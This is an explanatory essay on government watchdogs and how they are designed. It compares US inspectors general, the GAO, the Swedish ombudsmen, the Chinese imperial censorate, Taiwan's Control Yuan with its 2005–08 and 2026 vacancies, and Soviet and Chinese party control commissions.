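# Inspectors general, auditors and ombudsmen: watchdogs inside government

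## What government watchdogs are and how they are built

A government watchdog is an office that examines the conduct of a government body and reports what it finds. Most states have several. Watchdogs include inspectors general in US federal agencies, national audit offices, parliamentary ombudsmen and the discipline commissions of communist party-states. They differ a good deal in whom they work for and what they can do about their findings.

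Government watchdogs exist because a parliament, president or emperor who hands power to officials cannot see everything the officials do with it. The officials know the work better and keep the records, and some have reasons to hide records of, for example, a contract given to a cousin, a failed programme or a prisoner beaten by guards. Scholars disagree about how serious this problem is. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) describes two camps. One assumes that bureaucrats systematically use their expertise to mislead legislators, and concludes that delegating power amounts to abdicating it. The other notes how much oversight legislatures carry out and assumes that it is enough. Neither assumption is likely to hold everywhere. Much depends on whether the overseer gets accurate information, and one way to get it is through a watchdog with the time, training and legal right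 to inspect the files.

But the watchdog is also a delegate, and often in an awkward position, because the people it watches may choose its head, pay its staff and hold the documents it needs. Oversight is *embedded* when the watchdog is part of the organisation it examines or depends on that organisation.

### Four kinds of office

In the United States, an inspector general (IG) heads an audit and investigation office inside a federal agency. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026) counts 70 IGs under federal statutes. IGs must report to both the head of their agency and Congress. They mainly conduct audits, inspections and investigations, and the IG for the Department of Veterans Affairs has used all three to examine how long veterans wait for medical care. A performance audit covered several medical facilities across a regional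 network, an inspection looked at a single facility in Alaska, and an investigation examined allegations that employees at a centre in North Carolina had manipulated waiting times to meet scheduling goals. Audits and inspections usually end in recommendations, while an investigation can lead to a prosecution or a dismissal.

A supreme audit institution (SAI) is a state's highest public auditor. It checks whether the accounts are accurate and whether officials spent the money lawfully, and many SAIs also assess whether the spending achieved anything. Some SAIs are courts of audit, whose members have a status close to that of judges, while others are offices led by a single auditor. The American SAI is the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which is part of the legislative branch and is led by the Comptroller General. According to GAO's *Acting U.S. Comptroller General*, the office begins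 work when a congressional committee requests it, when a law requires it, or on the Comptroller General's own authority.

An ombudsman is an official, usually chosen by parliament, who investigates complaints against public bodies and recommends remedies. These complaints are typically smaller and more personal than the matters an auditor examines, such as a refused benefit or an unanswered letter. The Swedish Parliamentary Ombudsmen's *Annual Report* (2024) describes the task as reviewing how the public sector applies the law, on behalf of the Riksdag (the Swedish parliament) and independently of the executive. The review also covers the courts, which most ombudsmen in other countries do not examine.

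The fourth kind of watchdog is the control commission, which communist parties use to investigate members and officials for corruption and breaches of discipline, and to punish those it finds guilty. A control commission judges officials by the party's orders as well as by the law and the accounts, which are what an auditor checks, so it can treat disloyalty as an offence alongside theft.

These names are only a rough guide to what each office does. IGs take complaints from agency employees much as ombudsmen take them from citizens. Swedish ombudsmen can also prosecute officials, a power few people would expect from the definition above.

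### Patrols and alarms

A watchdog can look for violations itself or wait for others to report them. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, named these two methods "police patrol" and "fire alarm" oversight, terms political scientists still use. In police patrol oversight, Congress examines a sample of agency activities on its own initiative to catch and discourage violations. In fire alarm oversight, Congress sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine official decisions, complain about them and seek a remedy, and legislators respond to the complaints.

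McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress had sensibly preferred "fire alarms", which rely on complaints from outside, to "police patrols", in which it looks for problems itself. They were responding to the view that Congress neglected oversight. On patrol, legislators spend hours on agencies that have done nothing wrong, or on wrongs that no voter minds. An alarm brings them a constituent's grievance, and other people do much of the work of finding it.

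Alarms, however, work only if someone knows about the harm and dares to report it. A padded contract spreads its cost over every taxpayer, so no single taxpayer notices. A person under secret surveillance doesn't know there is anything to complain about. Patrols are most useful in cases like these, where the victims cannot see the harm. Alarms can also be unreliable, because some complainants are mistaken or are settling scores.

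Most watchdogs both respond to complaints and look for problems themselves. *The Act with Instruction for the Parliamentary Ombudsmen* (2023), which governs the Swedish office, provides for complaints from the public and for inspections and other investigations that the ombudsmen think necessary. US inspectors general carry out reviews that statutes require, that Congress requests or that they start themselves, and they must protect the identity of employees who bring them complaints. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) also looks for problems without waiting for complaints, but legislators often choose what it examines.

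### Five questions about design

Whatever an office's title, five questions bring out most of what matters about its construction.

**Who appoints the head, and who can remove that person?** The President nominates 35 of the 70 US inspectors general, with Senate confirmation. The other 35 are appointed by the heads of the agencies they examine. For the Comptroller General, a commission of ten congressional leaders from both parties recommends at least three people, the President typically nominates one of them, and the Senate votes. The Comptroller General serves a single 15-year term and so has no reappointment to seek. *Removal protection* is any rule that limits who may dismiss a watchdog, for what reasons or by what procedure. A common strict form is *for-cause removal*, which allows dismissal only on stated grounds such as neglect of duty or misconduct.

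An *access right* is a legal right to see the records, systems and people of the body under examination. Sweden gives its parliamentary ombudsmen a broad one. *Chapter 13, Article 6* (2023) of the constitution, as the Swedish Parliamentary Ombudsmen publish it, requires courts, authorities and their employees to give an ombudsman the information he or she requests and access to their records. An ombudsman can enforce a request with a fine of up to SEK 10,000. The right does not cover the Government or its ministers, because the governing act places them outside the ombudsmen's supervision.

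US law requires the President to show Congress both the budget an executive-branch inspector general (IG) originally requested and the amount the President proposes, along with any comment from the IG that the lower sum would "substantially inhibit" the work. This lets Congress see a proposed cut but doesn't prevent it. IGs at smaller agencies get their money from the agency's own account, and the Congressional Research Service points out that this money may be easier to move elsewhere.

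Whether a watchdog may publish its reports matters because officials can shelve a report that only they receive. Most US inspectors general must post their audits and inspections online within three days of giving the agency head the final version. The inspectors general for the CIA and for the intelligence community have no explicit duty to do so.

Many watchdogs can demand documents, but far fewer can order an agency to change what it does. The power to punish makes officials fear a watchdog, but it also makes the office more worth capturing.

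The table shows the formal rules on removal, access and money for four offices. The rules for the Comptroller General come from Title 31 of the US Code. Those for the National Supervisory Commission, the state body that heads China's system of control commissions, come from China's constitution, as amended in 2018, and its Supervision Law.

| | US inspector general (presidential appointee) | US Comptroller General | Swedish parliamentary ombudsman | China's National Supervisory Commission |
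|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints? | President, with Senate consent; almost always no fixed term | President, with Senate consent, after a congressional commission recommends names; one 15-year term | Riksdag, for six years; three more on re-election | National People's Congress elects the director for a five-year term; two consecutive terms at most |
| Who removes? | President, who must give Congress reasons, normally 30 days ahead | Congress, by impeachment or by joint resolution on stated grounds | Riksdag, if the ombudsman has lost its confidence and its constitution committee asks | National People's Congress |
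| What may it see? | The agency's records; may subpoena documents | Agency records; may sue for access | Records of courts and authorities; ministers lie outside its remit | Evidence from organisations and individuals; may search and seize |
| Who sets budget and staff? | Congress votes a separate account; the IG hires staff | Congress votes the money; the Comptroller General hires staff | Riksdag votes the money on the office's own proposal; the chief ombudsman decides on staff | State budget; shares staff and offices with the Communist Party's discipline commission |
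| May it publish? | Yes, with exceptions for secret matter | Yes, in reports and in testimony to Congress | Yes, in decisions and in an annual report to the Riksdag | Must disclose information on its work as the law provides; reports to the Congress's standing committee |
| Can it compel a remedy? | No; it recommends, and refers crimes to prosecutors | Generally no; it recommends | No, but it may prosecute officials | Yes; it may detain suspects and impose sanctions, and sends criminal cases to prosecutors |

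On paper, the Riksdag can dismiss an ombudsman more easily than Congress can dismiss the Comptroller General. Under *Lag om ändring i riksdagsordningen* (2023), it needs no finding of misconduct, only a loss of confidence and a request from its committee. But the ombudsman does not examine members of the Riksdag, so the people under scrutiny are not the ones who can dismiss the ombudsman. A US President, by contrast, can remove an IG and heads the branch that the IG examines. Who holds the power of removal may therefore matter more than how hard it is to use. Still, the Riksdag is not fully separate from the government, since a parliamentary majority normally supports the government of the day. The Riksdag (2026) has given first approval to a constitutional amendment that would make dismissing an ombudsman harder by setting a special voting and quorum rule. The amendment will take effect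 on January 1, 2027 if the parliament elected in autumn 2026 adopts it again.

### Accountability on paper and in practice

These offices give a democracy what is usually called horizontal accountability, a term from the political scientist Guillermo O'Donnell. In *Horizontal Accountability in New Democracies*, O'Donnell (1998) defined it as depending on state agencies that are "legally empowered—and factually willing and able" to act against possibly unlawful conduct by other state agencies, through anything from routine oversight to criminal sanctions or impeachment. These agencies include courts and legislatures as well as auditors and ombudsmen. Elections also make rulers answer to voters, which O'Donnell called vertical accountability, but they are infrequent and imprecise. Lührmann, Marquardt and Mechkova, in *Constraining Governments*, add diagonal accountability, which is accountability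 to the media and civil society.

O'Donnell's definition is narrower than the work of most watchdogs because it covers only conduct that may be unlawful, and much of what auditors find is legal but wasteful. The definition also presupposes that agencies have some autonomy from those they check. Emperors and ruling parties can send powerful inspectors against lower officials without accepting any check on themselves.

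His main worry was about presidents who win fair elections and then treat every other power as a nuisance. In the short term they tend to ignore the agencies that are supposed to control them, and over the longer term they prefer to eliminate, co-opt or neutralise those agencies. He did not think most of the officials involved were crooks. In years of conversations in several countries, he had met people who bent the rules while believing that they served the public good, and whose families and colleagues expected them to do so. He admitted that this was "undisciplined" ethnography, and it is thin evidence for a general claim, but it suggests why officials who are not trying to enrich themselves can still resist a watchdog.

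O'Donnell also argued that an oversight agency can rarely succeed alone. Its findings may move public opinion, but in major cases the result usually depends on courts or on legislators willing to act. His remedies included giving opposition parties a role in directing anti-corruption agencies and giving audit offices professional staff and independent resources.

The words "factually willing and able" distinguish actual independence, which shows in what the office does, from formal independence, which is set out in law. An office can have either without the other. An auditor protected by a strong statute may be timid, and an official whom the ruler could dismiss at any time may still write a damning report. Formal independence is fairly easy to read off the statutes, as in the table above, but actual independence is much harder to establish. The Congressional Research Service finds no standard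 definition of it even for US IGs, and quotes a 1989 GAO report saying that independence is largely "a state of mind of the auditor", which outsiders cannot easily assess. Besides pressure from above, the IGs' own professional standards list self-interest and familiarity with the people under review as threats to independence.

This makes a watchdog's record hard to interpret when no one has interfered with it. If its head has never been removed and it has never lost funding or access to files, its protections may be working, or it may never have reported anything that a powerful person minded. Better evidence comes from cases where the office found something unwelcome and someone had both the motive and the means to stop it.

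### Whom should the watchdog serve?

The oldest view is that a watchdog should serve the ruler, who needs to know what distant officials are doing in the ruler's name. In communist party-states it serves the ruling party, on the view that the party leads the state and must therefore discipline the people who run it. Supporters of the parliamentary ombudsman argue that it should serve parliament, which makes the laws but does not run the departments that apply them. Others want it to serve the constitution, with an independent status that neither the government nor a temporary majority can easily take away. American inspectors general are designed to serve both their agency and Congress, so that the agency head can correct a fault and Congress can find out if nobody has. Opponents of all these views argue that a watchdog within the executive should answer only to the elected executive, because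 voters chose the president, not the inspector, to run that branch.

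## The Chinese imperial censorate and Taiwan's Control Yuan

For about two thousand years, Chinese emperors employed officials to report on other officials. Historians call this institution the censorate, after the Roman censors, who watched over public morals. It goes back to the Qin dynasty (221–207 BC) and is probably the best-known example of a watchdog that served the ruler.

### Why a ruler might protect whoever tells him the truth

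An emperor relied on thousands of officials he would never meet. A magistrate who stole part of the grain tax had good reason to report a bad harvest, and a superior who had recommended him or taken a share had good reason to pass on the false report. The emperor bore the loss, because the grain was his and any hungry peasants who rebelled would be rebelling against him. He therefore had a stronger interest in the truth than almost anyone else at court, and he could protect a censor who told him, since no minister could dismiss a censor he wanted to keep.

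The emperor could also act quickly. A censor had to persuade only him, whereas a modern auditor who finds something scandalous has to hope that legislators, prosecutors or newspapers take it up. The argument assumes only that the emperor wanted to stop his own officials from stealing from him, even if he was not a good man.

The Kangxi emperor of the Qing dynasty came close to this ideal in 1688. *Heard on the Wind* (Guy, 2021) describes how the emperor, who wanted to know more about the state of affairs than his court was telling him, signalled that he would accept impeachments based on hearsay. This mattered because a junior official could rarely get documentary proof against a powerful one. A censor named Guo Xiu responded by accusing some of the most important men at court, including the grand secretary Mingzhu.

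But Guo was reading the emperor's signals as well as following his Confucian convictions. He impeached senior courtiers once he had reason to think that the emperor would welcome it. A watchdog like this can be fearless towards the most powerful minister in the country and still never raise anything the ruler would prefer not to hear.### How the Ming censors worked

Under the Ming dynasty (1368–1644), the Censorate was a branch of the central government, separate from the ministries and the military commissions, and answered directly to the emperor. Investigating censors, who held a low rank, the seventh of nine, did most of its work. Some of them toured the provinces as regional inspectors, usually for a year at a time. They heard complaints from local people, reviewed the treatment of prisoners, checked records and reported on the officials there. A second, smaller Censorate in Nanjing,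 with nominally thirty investigating censors, covered only that city and its surroundings.

Officials in six separate Offices of Scrutiny, one for each ministry, read the papers that passed between their ministry and the throne. They could send back a faulty document for reconsideration, even an imperial order. They also tracked whether the ministry had carried out the emperor's orders, so an official in Beijing could notice that nobody had answered an order to fill a granary that a touring inspector had found empty.

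Members of both institutions could impeach, which in China meant sending the emperor a memorial (a formal written submission) that accused an official by name. A censor didn't need his superior's permission, so a man of the seventh rank could accuse a minister of the first. Giving the job to junior people made some sense, because they had less to lose than a senior official and more to gain from a reputation for courage. The censor could not decide the case himself. The emperor might punish the accused, order an inquiry, ignore the memorial or punish the censor for sending it.

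The censors also had a duty to remonstrate, that is, to tell the emperor when he was wrong. In the 1620s, the Censorate and the Offices of Scrutiny together had about 170 "speaking officials", whose duties included criticising the emperor's mistaken or inappropriate acts (Dardess, *Blood and History in China*, 2002). Confucian teaching held that a loyal servant corrects his master, but self-interest gave an emperor much less reason to accept this criticism than to accept reports on his officials. He gained from learning that a magistrate was stealing, but he might see no benefit in a lecture on his own conduct, and he was the only person who could protect the critic.

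Remonstrance could nevertheless work if enough officials persisted. For fifteen years, the Wanli emperor (reigned 1573–1620) put off naming his oldest son as heir, which violated the dynasty's house law. Officials in Beijing protested fervently, and in 1601 he angrily gave in.

The Hong Kong *Ombudsman Report* compares the censorate with the modern ombudsman and concludes that the censorate's primary function seems to have been to control the bureaucracy in the direct interest of the executive. A peasant's complaint about a magistrate was useful as evidence against the magistrate, and redressing the peasant's grievance was secondary.

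Charles Hucker's classic study, *The censorial system of Ming China* (1966), compares the censors' work in a fairly settled decade, 1424–34, with their work in the turbulent years 1620–27. The comparison is useful because the censors had much the same formal powers in both periods but served very different emperors. The Xuande emperor wanted an effective Censorate, and in 1428 he removed its corrupt head and appointed a strict successor, who purged the staff. Two centuries later, the Tianqi emperor had a favourite to protect from the censors.

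### Yang Lian accuses the emperor's favourite

The Tianqi Emperor came to the throne in 1620 as a teenager and left much of the governing to a palace eunuch named Wei Zhongxian. In 1624 Yang Lian, one of the most senior officials in the Censorate, submitted a memorial that charged Wei with twenty-four great crimes, including usurping the emperor's authority over edicts and causing deaths inside the palace.

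Tianqi needed reports like Yang's to learn what his servants were hiding, since Wei was taking over his powers, but he rebuked Yang. According to the dynasty's official history, compiled later under the Qing, the emperor had one of Wei's allies, a eunuch, read the memorial aloud, and the eunuch left out the most damaging passages. Tianqi was also to blame, because other officials denounced Wei and he still kept him.

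Yang lost his post later that year. In 1625 the imperial police arrested him and took him north to Beijing, while crowds of tradesmen and commoners wept, offered sacrifices and donated money. He died in prison after torture. An anonymous witness, who had worked undercover in the prison as an orderly, left a detailed account of what six prisoners suffered that year. Dardess calls the purge one of the most gruesome political repressions in China's history up to that time. It was still going on when the emperor died in September 1627.

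Yang belonged to the Donglin, a Confucian moral movement and political faction whose leaders had worked to get sympathisers into key offices. Dardess thinks the Donglin's radicals made compromise almost impossible, because they claimed complete moral certainty and treated their opponents as evil. A narrower charge from someone with no faction behind him might have had a better hearing. Still, if Tianqi suspected that the accusation was partisan, he could have ordered an inquiry into it. Instead, he let the man Yang had accused destroy him.

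The victims had nobody but the emperor to turn to, and Dardess finds that none of them considered challenging his right to decide. When police came for another Donglin man in Suzhou in 1626, shopkeepers and labourers rioted, but the Donglin officials obeyed the imperial orders and gave themselves up. The censors recovered only when Tianqi's successor took over. Wei killed himself soon afterwards, and a censor named Huang Zongchang then impeached more than a hundred of Wei's followers. Others later impeached Huang, partly in revenge.

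### Sun Yat-sen's separate branch

Sun Yat-sen, the revolutionary who became the first president of the Chinese republic in 1912, wanted to abolish the monarchy but keep its censors. His plan for a constitution had five branches of government: the usual legislature, executive and judiciary, plus one to examine candidates for public office and another to supervise officials. The last two had roots in imperial practice.

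Sun opposed giving supervision to parliament, as most Western states did, because a legislature with the power to investigate and impeach could use it to bully the executive into submission. A separate branch would be independent of both. The Nationalist government opened the Control Yuan in 1931 ("yuan" is the Chinese word for each of the five branches), and the 1947 constitution, which Taiwan still uses with amendments, kept it. Taiwan Review's *The Chinese Control Yuan in Historical Perspective* (1954) explains it as a blend of Chinese and foreign institutions, which is why a body with the power of impeachment exists alongside the legislature.

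Its members have several powers:

- They can impeach an official for breaking the law or neglecting duty. Two members propose the case, at least nine review it, and if they approve, it goes to the Disciplinary Court, which decides on the punishment.
- Censure is for urgent cases. The members ask the official's superior to suspend the official or take other prompt action.
- Corrective measures are aimed at agencies. The members tell the cabinet or a ministry what has gone wrong, and it has to report what it has done about it.
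- The National Audit Office, which belongs to the Control Yuan, audits public accounts.

The members also decide fines under the laws on political donations, officials' asset declarations and conflicts of interest, so they can scrutinize opposition politicians too. Some of the members make up the National Human Rights Commission.

Under the 1947 constitution, provincial and city councils elected the Control Yuan's members, and it was in effect a chamber of parliament. Constitutional amendments in 1992 ended those elections, which were notorious for vote-buying, and made the members presidential appointees who are supposed to act independently of political parties. The Control Yuan has 29 members, who serve six-year terms. Since 2000, the Legislative Yuan (Taiwan's parliament) has had to approve the president's nominees.

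This solved the problem that led to Yang Lian's death, at least on paper, because no single person can now dismiss the members for an unwelcome finding. But it made the office depend on two other branches agreeing every six years, and the constitution did not provide for a deadlock.

### The vacancy of 2005–08

The members' terms ran out at the start of 2005, when President Chen Shui-bian of the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) faced an opposition-controlled legislature. Opposition legislators kept his nominees off the agenda. *賴清德若要步陳水扁後塵，阿扁也會說不智*, an editorial in the Taiwanese daily 聯合報, blames Chen for choosing such political nominees, and also points to bitterness over the shooting on the eve of the 2004 presidential election. The seats stayed empty for about three and a half years.

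The staff went on accepting petitions but could not open formal investigations, and no one could impeach or censure officials. More than 30,000 cases piled up. The next members took two years to clear them, by which time many were out of date. Meanwhile, the staff had gathered material on the case of Chiang Kuo-ching, an airman whom the military had executed for a murder he did not commit, and the new members took up the investigation that eventually cleared his name.

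The Constitutional Court addressed the deadlock in August 2007, in Judicial Yuan Interpretation No. 632. The justices held that the president must nominate members in time, that the legislature must exercise its power of consent in time, and that neither may paralyse the Control Yuan by doing nothing. They added that a statute could provide a way to keep the office running between one set of members and the next. The seats remained empty for another year, until a new president, Ma Ying-jeou, made nominations that a friendly legislature approved.

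### Empty again in 2026

President Lai Ching-te, also of the DPP, likewise faces an opposition majority of the Kuomintang (KMT) and the smaller Taiwan People's Party (TPP). In early 2025 that majority cut most of the Control Yuan's operating expenses from the year's budget. The cut hampered the members but left them in office, and the end of their terms on 31 July 2026 had a greater effect.

Lai named 29 candidates in June, two of whom declined. On 29 September the legislature rejected the other 27 (Focus Taiwan, *KMT, TPP legislators reject all 27 of Lai's Control Yuan nominees*, 2026). None received the 57 votes needed.

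The Control Yuan still has its building and its staff, who register and analyse complaints. 王's *監院「停擺模式」啟動！沒監委彈劾、 政治獻金裁罰全卡住* (2026), published on the first day of the vacancy, reports that no one can impeach an official or approve a fine. Even finished impeachments are at risk, because if the Disciplinary Court gives its first ruling now, no member can decide within the 20 days allowed whether to appeal. The Control Yuan said in a statement after the vote that it receives over a thousand petitions a month (台灣好新聞, *監委人事案遭藍白封殺 監院：嚴正抗議「全院打一人」、「追殺政敵工具」指控*, 2026).

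Publication of officials' asset declarations has also suffered. In early September the opposition parties accused the Control Yuan of withholding the declarations from the public, and its staff replied that the body had no members (Lin, Chen and Chin, 2026, *KMT and TPP caucuses slam the Control Yuan*). The same parties voted down the nominees later that month.

Interpretation No. 632 is less useful in the 2026 dispute. In 2005 the legislature refused to vote, which the justices called unconstitutional, but in 2026 it did vote. An opinion article, 聯合新聞網's *監院空窗 別讓制度改革空轉*, argues that voting against individual nominees raises no constitutional problem. It warns instead of an endless cycle of nominations and rejections, and notes that nobody has created the stopgap mechanism the justices suggested. The court also has vacancies of its own. Seven of its 15 justices retired in October 2024, and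 Focus Taiwan's *Lawmaker, Presidential Office chief clash over grand justice vacancies* (2026) reports that the legislature has rejected two lists of replacements.

### Should Taiwan abolish it?

The opposition complains that the Control Yuan serves the ruling party. 曾 (2026), in *藍白又要全面封殺!監委同意權29日投票 監院面臨空轉危機*, reports that many KMT legislators think it pursues minor officials but dares not touch powerful ones. In late 2025 the KMT and TPP asked it to impeach the premier, and it declined to take the case. Then, when it had no members in office, its staff wrote to Taipei's education department about a publicly funded exchange trip by the son of the city's KMT mayor. Critics compared the Control Yuan to the Embroidered Uniform Guard, the Ming emperors' secret police, which ran the prison where Yang Lian died. The TPP has its own grievance because its founder, Ko Wen-je, is fighting a NT$2.4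 million fine in court over political donations.

The Control Yuan calls the charge of persecution baseless and says its staff were neutral and followed the normal procedure for preliminary inquiries. Two days before their terms ended, its members impeached the government's former chief trade negotiator for workplace bullying. That weakens the claim that they never challenged the ruling side, though a bullying case is politically safer than one about a premier's decisions.

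Abolition has support well beyond the opposition. The DPP has long favoured a government of three branches, and in June 2026 parties from across the political spectrum signalled support for ending the Control Yuan, according to Focus Taiwan's *Cross-party support to abolish Control Yuan grows as nominee withdraws* (2026). The editorial in 聯合報 adds that the DPP has meanwhile been happy to use seats on it as rewards. Abolition requires a constitutional amendment, which no party can pass alone because it needs a three-quarters vote in the legislature and then the approval of more than half of all eligible voters in a referendum. It is also unclear where the Control Yuan's powers should go, since giving them to the legislature would create the arrangement that Sun set out to avoid.

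The defenders mostly argue about what should happen first. Chen Yung-hsing, Lai's nominee for president of the Control Yuan, said that as long as nobody can abolish it, the task is to reform it (黃, 2026, *監委27被提名人全封殺 陳永興轟藍白「癱瘓政府運作」*). The Judicial Reform Foundation, a civil society group that has often criticised the Control Yuan, asked who would investigate cases before a replacement exists. It was among 14 groups that had asked legislators to judge each nominee separately, without insisting that any of them pass (張, 2026, *國民黨、民眾黨全面封殺監察院人事案！司改會：誰來回應人民冤屈*). The foundation asked what evidence made each of the 27 nominees unfit.

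The opposition's blanket rejection is hard to defend as a judgement on individuals. But the opposition also gave up an office that could investigate a government it distrusts, and it is unlikely to have done so if it had expected the nominees to use that power against Lai. Sun's design protects members from dismissal once they are in office, but a party that thinks the president has packed the Control Yuan can do little except keep the seats empty.

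## Control commissions in communist party-states

The communist parties that took power in Russia and later in mainland China gave the job of supervising officials to their own control commissions rather than to a separate branch of government, which Sun Yat-sen had favored.

### Why a party would police itself

In a one-party state, the party committee of a province effectively chooses the governor, the chief judge, the chief prosecutor and the editor of the main newspaper. A judge trying the party secretary would therefore owe his job to the defendant. There is also no opposition party that could benefit from a scandal. Defenders of control commissions conclude that only the party itself can discipline officials.

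They also argue that the inspectorate must be strong and central, because local officials protect each other. *Pragmatists and Puritans* (Getty 1997), a history of Soviet party inspectors in the 1930s, gives an example. An inspector from Ukraine told his colleagues that the director of a state farm had sold 450 of its pigs without permission. One of them asked what the district party committee thought. The committee, the district council and the prosecutor had all received pigs from the farm. An inspector from the capital, who owes nothing to anyone in the district, is more likely to object.

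As an argument about districts, this is a good one. It leaves open who inspects the capital.

### Lenin's plan for Rabkrin

The Soviet government set up the Workers' and Peasants' Inspectorate, or Rabkrin, in February 1920, with Stalin as its first head. Rabkrin supervised the whole state administration, and teams of workers and peasants could walk into a ministry and watch officials at work. By 1922 it had about 12,000 employees. They were poorly paid, and few belonged to the party. In *Tasks of the Workers' and Peasants' Inspection*, which he wrote in 1921 and *Pravda* published in 1927, Lenin argued that the inspectors' duty was more to improve things than to "detect" and "expose".

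By early 1923 Lenin thought Rabkrin had failed. In *Better Fewer, But Better* (Lenin, 1923), he wrote that it did not have "the slightest authority" and that everybody knew no institution was worse organised. He asked whether any of its chiefs could honestly tell him what practical purpose it served. He blamed the failure partly on the government's haste, writing that five years of "bustle" over reform had given the impression of progress while clogging up the offices.

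Lenin (1923), in *How We Should Reorganise the Workers' and Peasants' Inspection*, proposed to cut the staff of the Inspection, known as Rabkrin, to 300 or 400 well-paid people and to combine it with the Central Control Commission, the party's disciplinary body. The party congress would elect 75 to 100 workers and peasants as new members of the commission, with the same rights as members of the Central Committee, which governed the party between congresses. Recruits to Rabkrin's staff would need recommendations from several Communists and would have to pass tests on the state apparatus and on management, including office routine. Lenin also wanted to send people to Germany or Britain to collect books on management.

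Lenin expected people to object to merging the party's Central Control Commission with Rabkrin, the state inspectorate, and replied that the foreign ministry had combined party and state work from the beginning. The merger would also give inspectors the authority they lacked, because officials who could ignore a Rabkrin clerk would hesitate to ignore someone of Central Committee rank.

In the most ambitious part of the plan, a fixed number of commission members would attend every meeting of the Politburo, the small group that ran the party, and examine its documents. Nobody should be able to use their authority to stop them from asking questions and verifying papers, not even the General Secretary, a post Stalin had held since April 1922.

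Lenin saw that the inspectors would need power over the leader, but he gave them little protection from that leader. His safeguard was that they should be "irreproachable Communists". They would go through the same party screening as Central Committee members, so a leader who controlled the party's appointments could pick his own inspectors.

### How Stalin used the commission

The party congress of April 1923 joined the two bodies and enlarged the commission, but it let only the commission's leading members attend Central Committee meetings, without a vote. The commission still looked independent on paper, because nobody could sit on both a party committee and a control commission, and it could pursue a member of any rank.

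According to Getty, Stalin's faction took control of the commission early. Its leaders in the 1920s were all loyal to him, and they treated dissent as a breach of discipline. Lenin had wanted the commission to meet jointly with the Central Committee so it could monitor the leadership. The two bodies met jointly thirteen times in the 1920s, but Stalin's side used the commission's votes to increase its majorities against Trotsky and other opponents.

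The commissions also did much routine work. In the region around Smolensk, the local commission and Rabkrin processed more than 29,000 complaints in 1933. Commissions also heard appeals from people whom party committees had expelled, and in 1931 the Smolensk region's commission readmitted 55 percent of them. The commissions could offer a remedy to a junior member with a grievance against a local boss.

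A local control commission was less useful against the party boss, because party committees controlled who sat on it. By the late 1920s, many commissions did little more than carry out tasks for the committees they were supposed to police.

In 1934 Stalin replaced Rabkrin and the Central Control Commission with a Party Control Commission and a Soviet Control Commission, one for the party and one for the state. Getty doubts that Stalin did this to gain control of the old commission, because he already controlled it and kept many of its leaders. The aim was to take inspection away from the provincial party secretaries. Moscow would now appoint the Party Control Commission's representative in each region, who would answer only to Moscow. Stalin told the party congress that nine-tenths of the party's failures came from the lack of a proper system for checking whether decisions were carried out.

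### An inspector in Smolensk

Leonid Paparde became the new commission's representative in Smolensk in 1935. The party secretary there, Ivan Rumiantsev, had run the region since 1929, and factories and a district were named after him. Both men were Stalinists, but Moscow judged Rumiantsev by his harvests and Paparde by how many people he investigated and expelled.

Those goals conflicted because managers often had to break the rules to meet the plan. Two of them told another inspector that they had orders to build but no materials, and that suppliers would provide nails and glass only in exchange for meat, bread and money. "If we wait, we cannot build. If we break the law, we can." They went ahead with the exchange. The inspector considered this a crime, but a party secretary who needed the building had good reason to ignore it.

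In March 1936 the regional party secretaries got Stalin to restrain the inspectors. New resolutions required each representative to tell the regional secretary his work plans, so Rumiantsev would know in advance what Paparde meant to examine, but they also declared that the representatives remained independent. Nikolai Ezhov, the commission's head, told the representatives that their job was to verify that people carried out decisions, not to think up new questions.

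A year later Stalin turned on the secretaries. In June 1937 his lieutenant Lazar Kaganovich came to Smolensk and supervised the arrest of Rumiantsev and nearly all the region's leaders. Paparde became acting second secretary and began persecuting Rumiantsev's remaining friends. In January 1938 the police arrested Paparde too, over an alleged conspiracy led by his former boss in Siberia. A court tried him for fifteen minutes, and he was dead by the end of August. The press hardly mentioned the commission for two years.

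Getty reads the episode as a failed attempt to centralise the party without violence. It also shows that the inspector's formal position meant little. Stalin determined how independent Paparde was of Rumiantsev, and in 1936 he wanted Paparde to be less independent.

Later Soviet leaders kept reorganising the control bodies. In 1962 Khrushchev again merged party and state control, creating a single committee under the ambitious Alexander Shelepin. Shelepin helped to overthrow Khrushchev in 1964, but by plotting with colleagues rather than by investigating him. In 1965 Brezhnev and his colleagues split the committee to contain Shelepin. The state half, People's Control, lasted almost until the end of the Soviet Union.

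### China's discipline commissions

The Chinese party adopted the Soviet design and, with it, the problem of local capture. Its top inspectorate, the Central Commission for Discipline Inspection (CCDI), has existed in its present form since 1978. Li Xi, its secretary, sits on the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group that leads the party. Provinces, cities and counties have their own discipline commissions.

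Since 1982 the party's constitution has put local commissions under *dual leadership*. A city's commission answers both to the provincial commission above it and to the city's party committee. For a long time the party committee had more influence because it controlled the commission's money, staff and their careers, so the commission needed the support of the mayor's colleagues to investigate the mayor.

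From 2013 the party moved control of the commissions to higher levels. A local commission must now report its leads both to its own party committee and to the commission above it, which takes the main role in directing cases. The higher commission and the party's personnel department together nominate the local commission's chief and deputies. The CCDI stations teams inside central ministries and party departments. It also sends roving inspectors, much as the emperors sent censors. Xinhua's *China's anti-corruption campaign remains in focus in 2025* (2025) reports that two rounds of inspections that year completed coverage of every province.

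In March 2018, China took the last step by amending its constitution and passing a Supervision Law. The new National Supervisory Commission absorbed the Ministry of Supervision and the prosecutors' anti-corruption units. It has jurisdiction over everyone who exercises public power, including people outside the party, such as the manager of a state hospital. Because it shares staff with the CCDI, the same investigator can act for the party under party rules and for the state under the law. Lenin recommended a similar merger, but his plan also called for workers and peasants in the Politburo.

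### Liuzhi detention

The Supervision Law also created *liuzhi* ("retention in custody"), which replaced a form of detention the party had used for years without a basis in statute. A supervisory commission can hold an official suspected of a serious offence if the case is major or complex, or if the suspect might flee, commit suicide or destroy evidence. It can also hold people outside government suspected of paying bribes or taking part in the offence. The commission's leaders decide collectively whether to detain someone, and below provincial level they need approval from the commission above.

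The basic limit on detention is three months, which the commission can extend once by another three. Amendments in force since 1 June 2025 allow longer detention. If the suspect could face ten years or more in prison, the National Supervisory Commission can approve two further months. If a commission at provincial level or above discovers another major offence during the investigation, the national commission can let it restart the detention period once. A detention can therefore last more than a year.

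The amendments also let commissions compel someone to appear for questioning, or order a suspect to remain available under restrictions instead of going into *liuzhi*. Commissions can now also hold a person for about a week if he has turned himself in or confessed and seems likely to run away or kill himself.

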